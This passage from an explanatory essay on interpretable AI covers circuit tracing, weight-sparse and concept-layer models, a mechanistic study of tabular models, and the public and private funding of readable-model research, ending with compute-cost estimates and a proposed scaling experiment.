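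Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, connects such features into a diagram of how a model reached one answer. Gao and colleagues credit it with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. They also note that it doesn't fully explain what determines where attention heads attend, and that its general map of connections is so noisy that researchers need a new analysis for each prompt. An earlier method of the same kind produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

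Gao and colleagues tried to use their sparse models for this purpose too. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment, about when a line of code needs a colon, worked less well. Both experiments used the same ordinary model, which had only four layers.

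A 2026 result shows how analysis of trained networks can guide improvements to a narrower kind of model. According to Cheng and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that models with quite different designs had learned the same simple method of comparing a new row with the labelled rows and answering according to the most similar ones. It also found that many of the models' later layers do little. Cheng and colleagues therefore left those layers alone and changed the earlier ones and the artificial training data. Their model was rated 1,676, compared with 1,561 for the model they started with.

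This is useful to an engineer but would not satisfy the loan applicant. She would know that the bank's model compared her with similar borrowers, but not which borrowers it used or what made them similar. A model that fills in tables also does one kind of task, so finding a single method inside it is weak evidence that a chatbot contains anything as simple.

### Who paid for the narrowing

The gap is small, or may be small, between additive models and boosted trees, between concept models and black-box models on photographs of objects, and between Steerling and ordinary language models. The documented funding for this work came from outside these government programmes.

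EBM was a Microsoft project and would almost certainly exist without DARPA. Researchers from Microsoft and Cornell University had published its basic design by 2013, two years before DARPA drew up its programme. Tapli and colleagues thank the European Research Council (grant 853489), Germany's Krupp Foundation and TÜBİTAK, the Turkish science agency. Two of those are public bodies, so governments did help to narrow the gap for photographs, but not through these programmes. The better image networks that the concept models are built on came largely from private companies. With SigLIP supplying the concept scores, replacing ResNet-50 with Meta's Perception Encoder cut the loss from 1.18 points to 0.42.

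OpenAI employees wrote the whole paper on weight-sparse models, and its acknowledgements list no outside funder. Guide Labs is a private company. Respan's *guide labs vs mistral ai*, a vendor directory and so a weak source, lists it as having $9 million in early funding and backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Acknowledgements can leave out indirect help. A DARPA grant may have paid to train a researcher who later worked on concept models, or helped make explanation a respectable subject at a university. The MIT researchers who developed network dissection also belonged to a DARPA team, and their method matched parts of a network to human concepts before laboratories did the same with sparse autoencoders. But according to Gao and colleagues, other researchers found the first circuits in image networks in 2017, the year the DARPA teams started. The laboratories would probably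 have reached their present methods anyway, perhaps a little later.

DARPA can more directly claim work on explaining existing models, such as RISE and the saliency toolkit now among the Pentagon's testing tools. Neither makes a readable model more accurate. Assured Autonomy and Safeguarded AI aimed at proof rather than readability, and the largest network in the verification contest is still the one entered in 2022. AI-written proofs have advanced much faster, but they are about conventional software.

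### Too little money, or a method that fails at scale?

DARPA's published figures, which are incomplete, show about $73 million for Explainable AI and $59 million for Assured Autonomy. ARIA's £59 million is about $77 million at $1.30 to the pound. These total roughly $210 million over more than a decade. The start-up Harmonic has raised $295 million, and it is small compared with the companies that train frontier models.

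Very little of the public money went to readable models. DARPA classed many of its projects as attempts to make deep learning more explainable, but only two of the eleven Explainable AI teams built only interpretable learners. At the $800,000 to $2 million a year that Gunning told bidders to expect, two teams would have cost between $6 million and $16 million over four years. If Respan's figure is right, Guide Labs raised a similar amount and trained a language model with it, though by then chips, software and public data had made this far cheaper. On these numbers, DARPA never made a large investment in readable models, so it did not find out whether one would succeed.

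The other reading is that more money would have bought the same result. OpenAI has far more computing than any government programme discussed here, and its researchers still expect weight-sparse models to remain impractical. A rough calculation shows the scale. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one of Steerling's size needs

6 × 8 billion × 1.35 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

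A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 45,000 hours to train the model. At $2.50 an hour, that costs around $110,000, excluding salaries, data preparation and failed attempts. A weight-sparse model of the same ability would cost $11 million to $110 million, if the penalty of 100 to 1,000 times holds at that size. The upper figure is more than DARPA's published spending on all of Explainable AI, and it would produce a model well below the frontier.

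The second reading is therefore well supported for weight-sparse models and for proofs about large networks, but much less so for concept layers. If Madsen and colleagues are right, the cost of concept layers stays small as models grow, and they have mainly lacked people willing to pay for them. Additive models fall between the two. With more funding, researchers could find better combinations of features to add, but beyond some point the model stops being readable.

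An experiment could help to decide between the readings. Researchers would train pairs of language models, one with readable parts and one without, on the same data at several sizes. For each pair, they would measure how many times as much computing the readable model needs to predict text equally well. If the ratio is 1.2 at every size, a company can make even a frontier model readable with 20% more computing. If the ratio rises with size, say from 1.2 to 2 to 5, no fixed percentage of extra computing will be enough.

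Guide Labs has run a version of this experiment, but someone with no product to sell should check the results. The company used smaller models to forecast the full model's prediction error, and the forecast was accurate to within 0.11 nats, the usual unit for such errors. A miss of that size could hide a modest performance penalty that grows with scale. The check should also include scrambled labels, because if the model does not use the concept names, the absence of a penalty would not show that a model can be made explainable without losing performance.

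For models up to Steerling's size, what DARPA paid one team for a year would easily cover the computing for such a test. A pair of models that used 100 times as much computing would cost about $22 million, less than a third of ARIA's budget. If the penalty stayed small and the laboratories still didn't adopt the method, the obstacle would be the lack of any customer or regulator who insists on a model that people can read, rather than the size of the grants or the mathematics.
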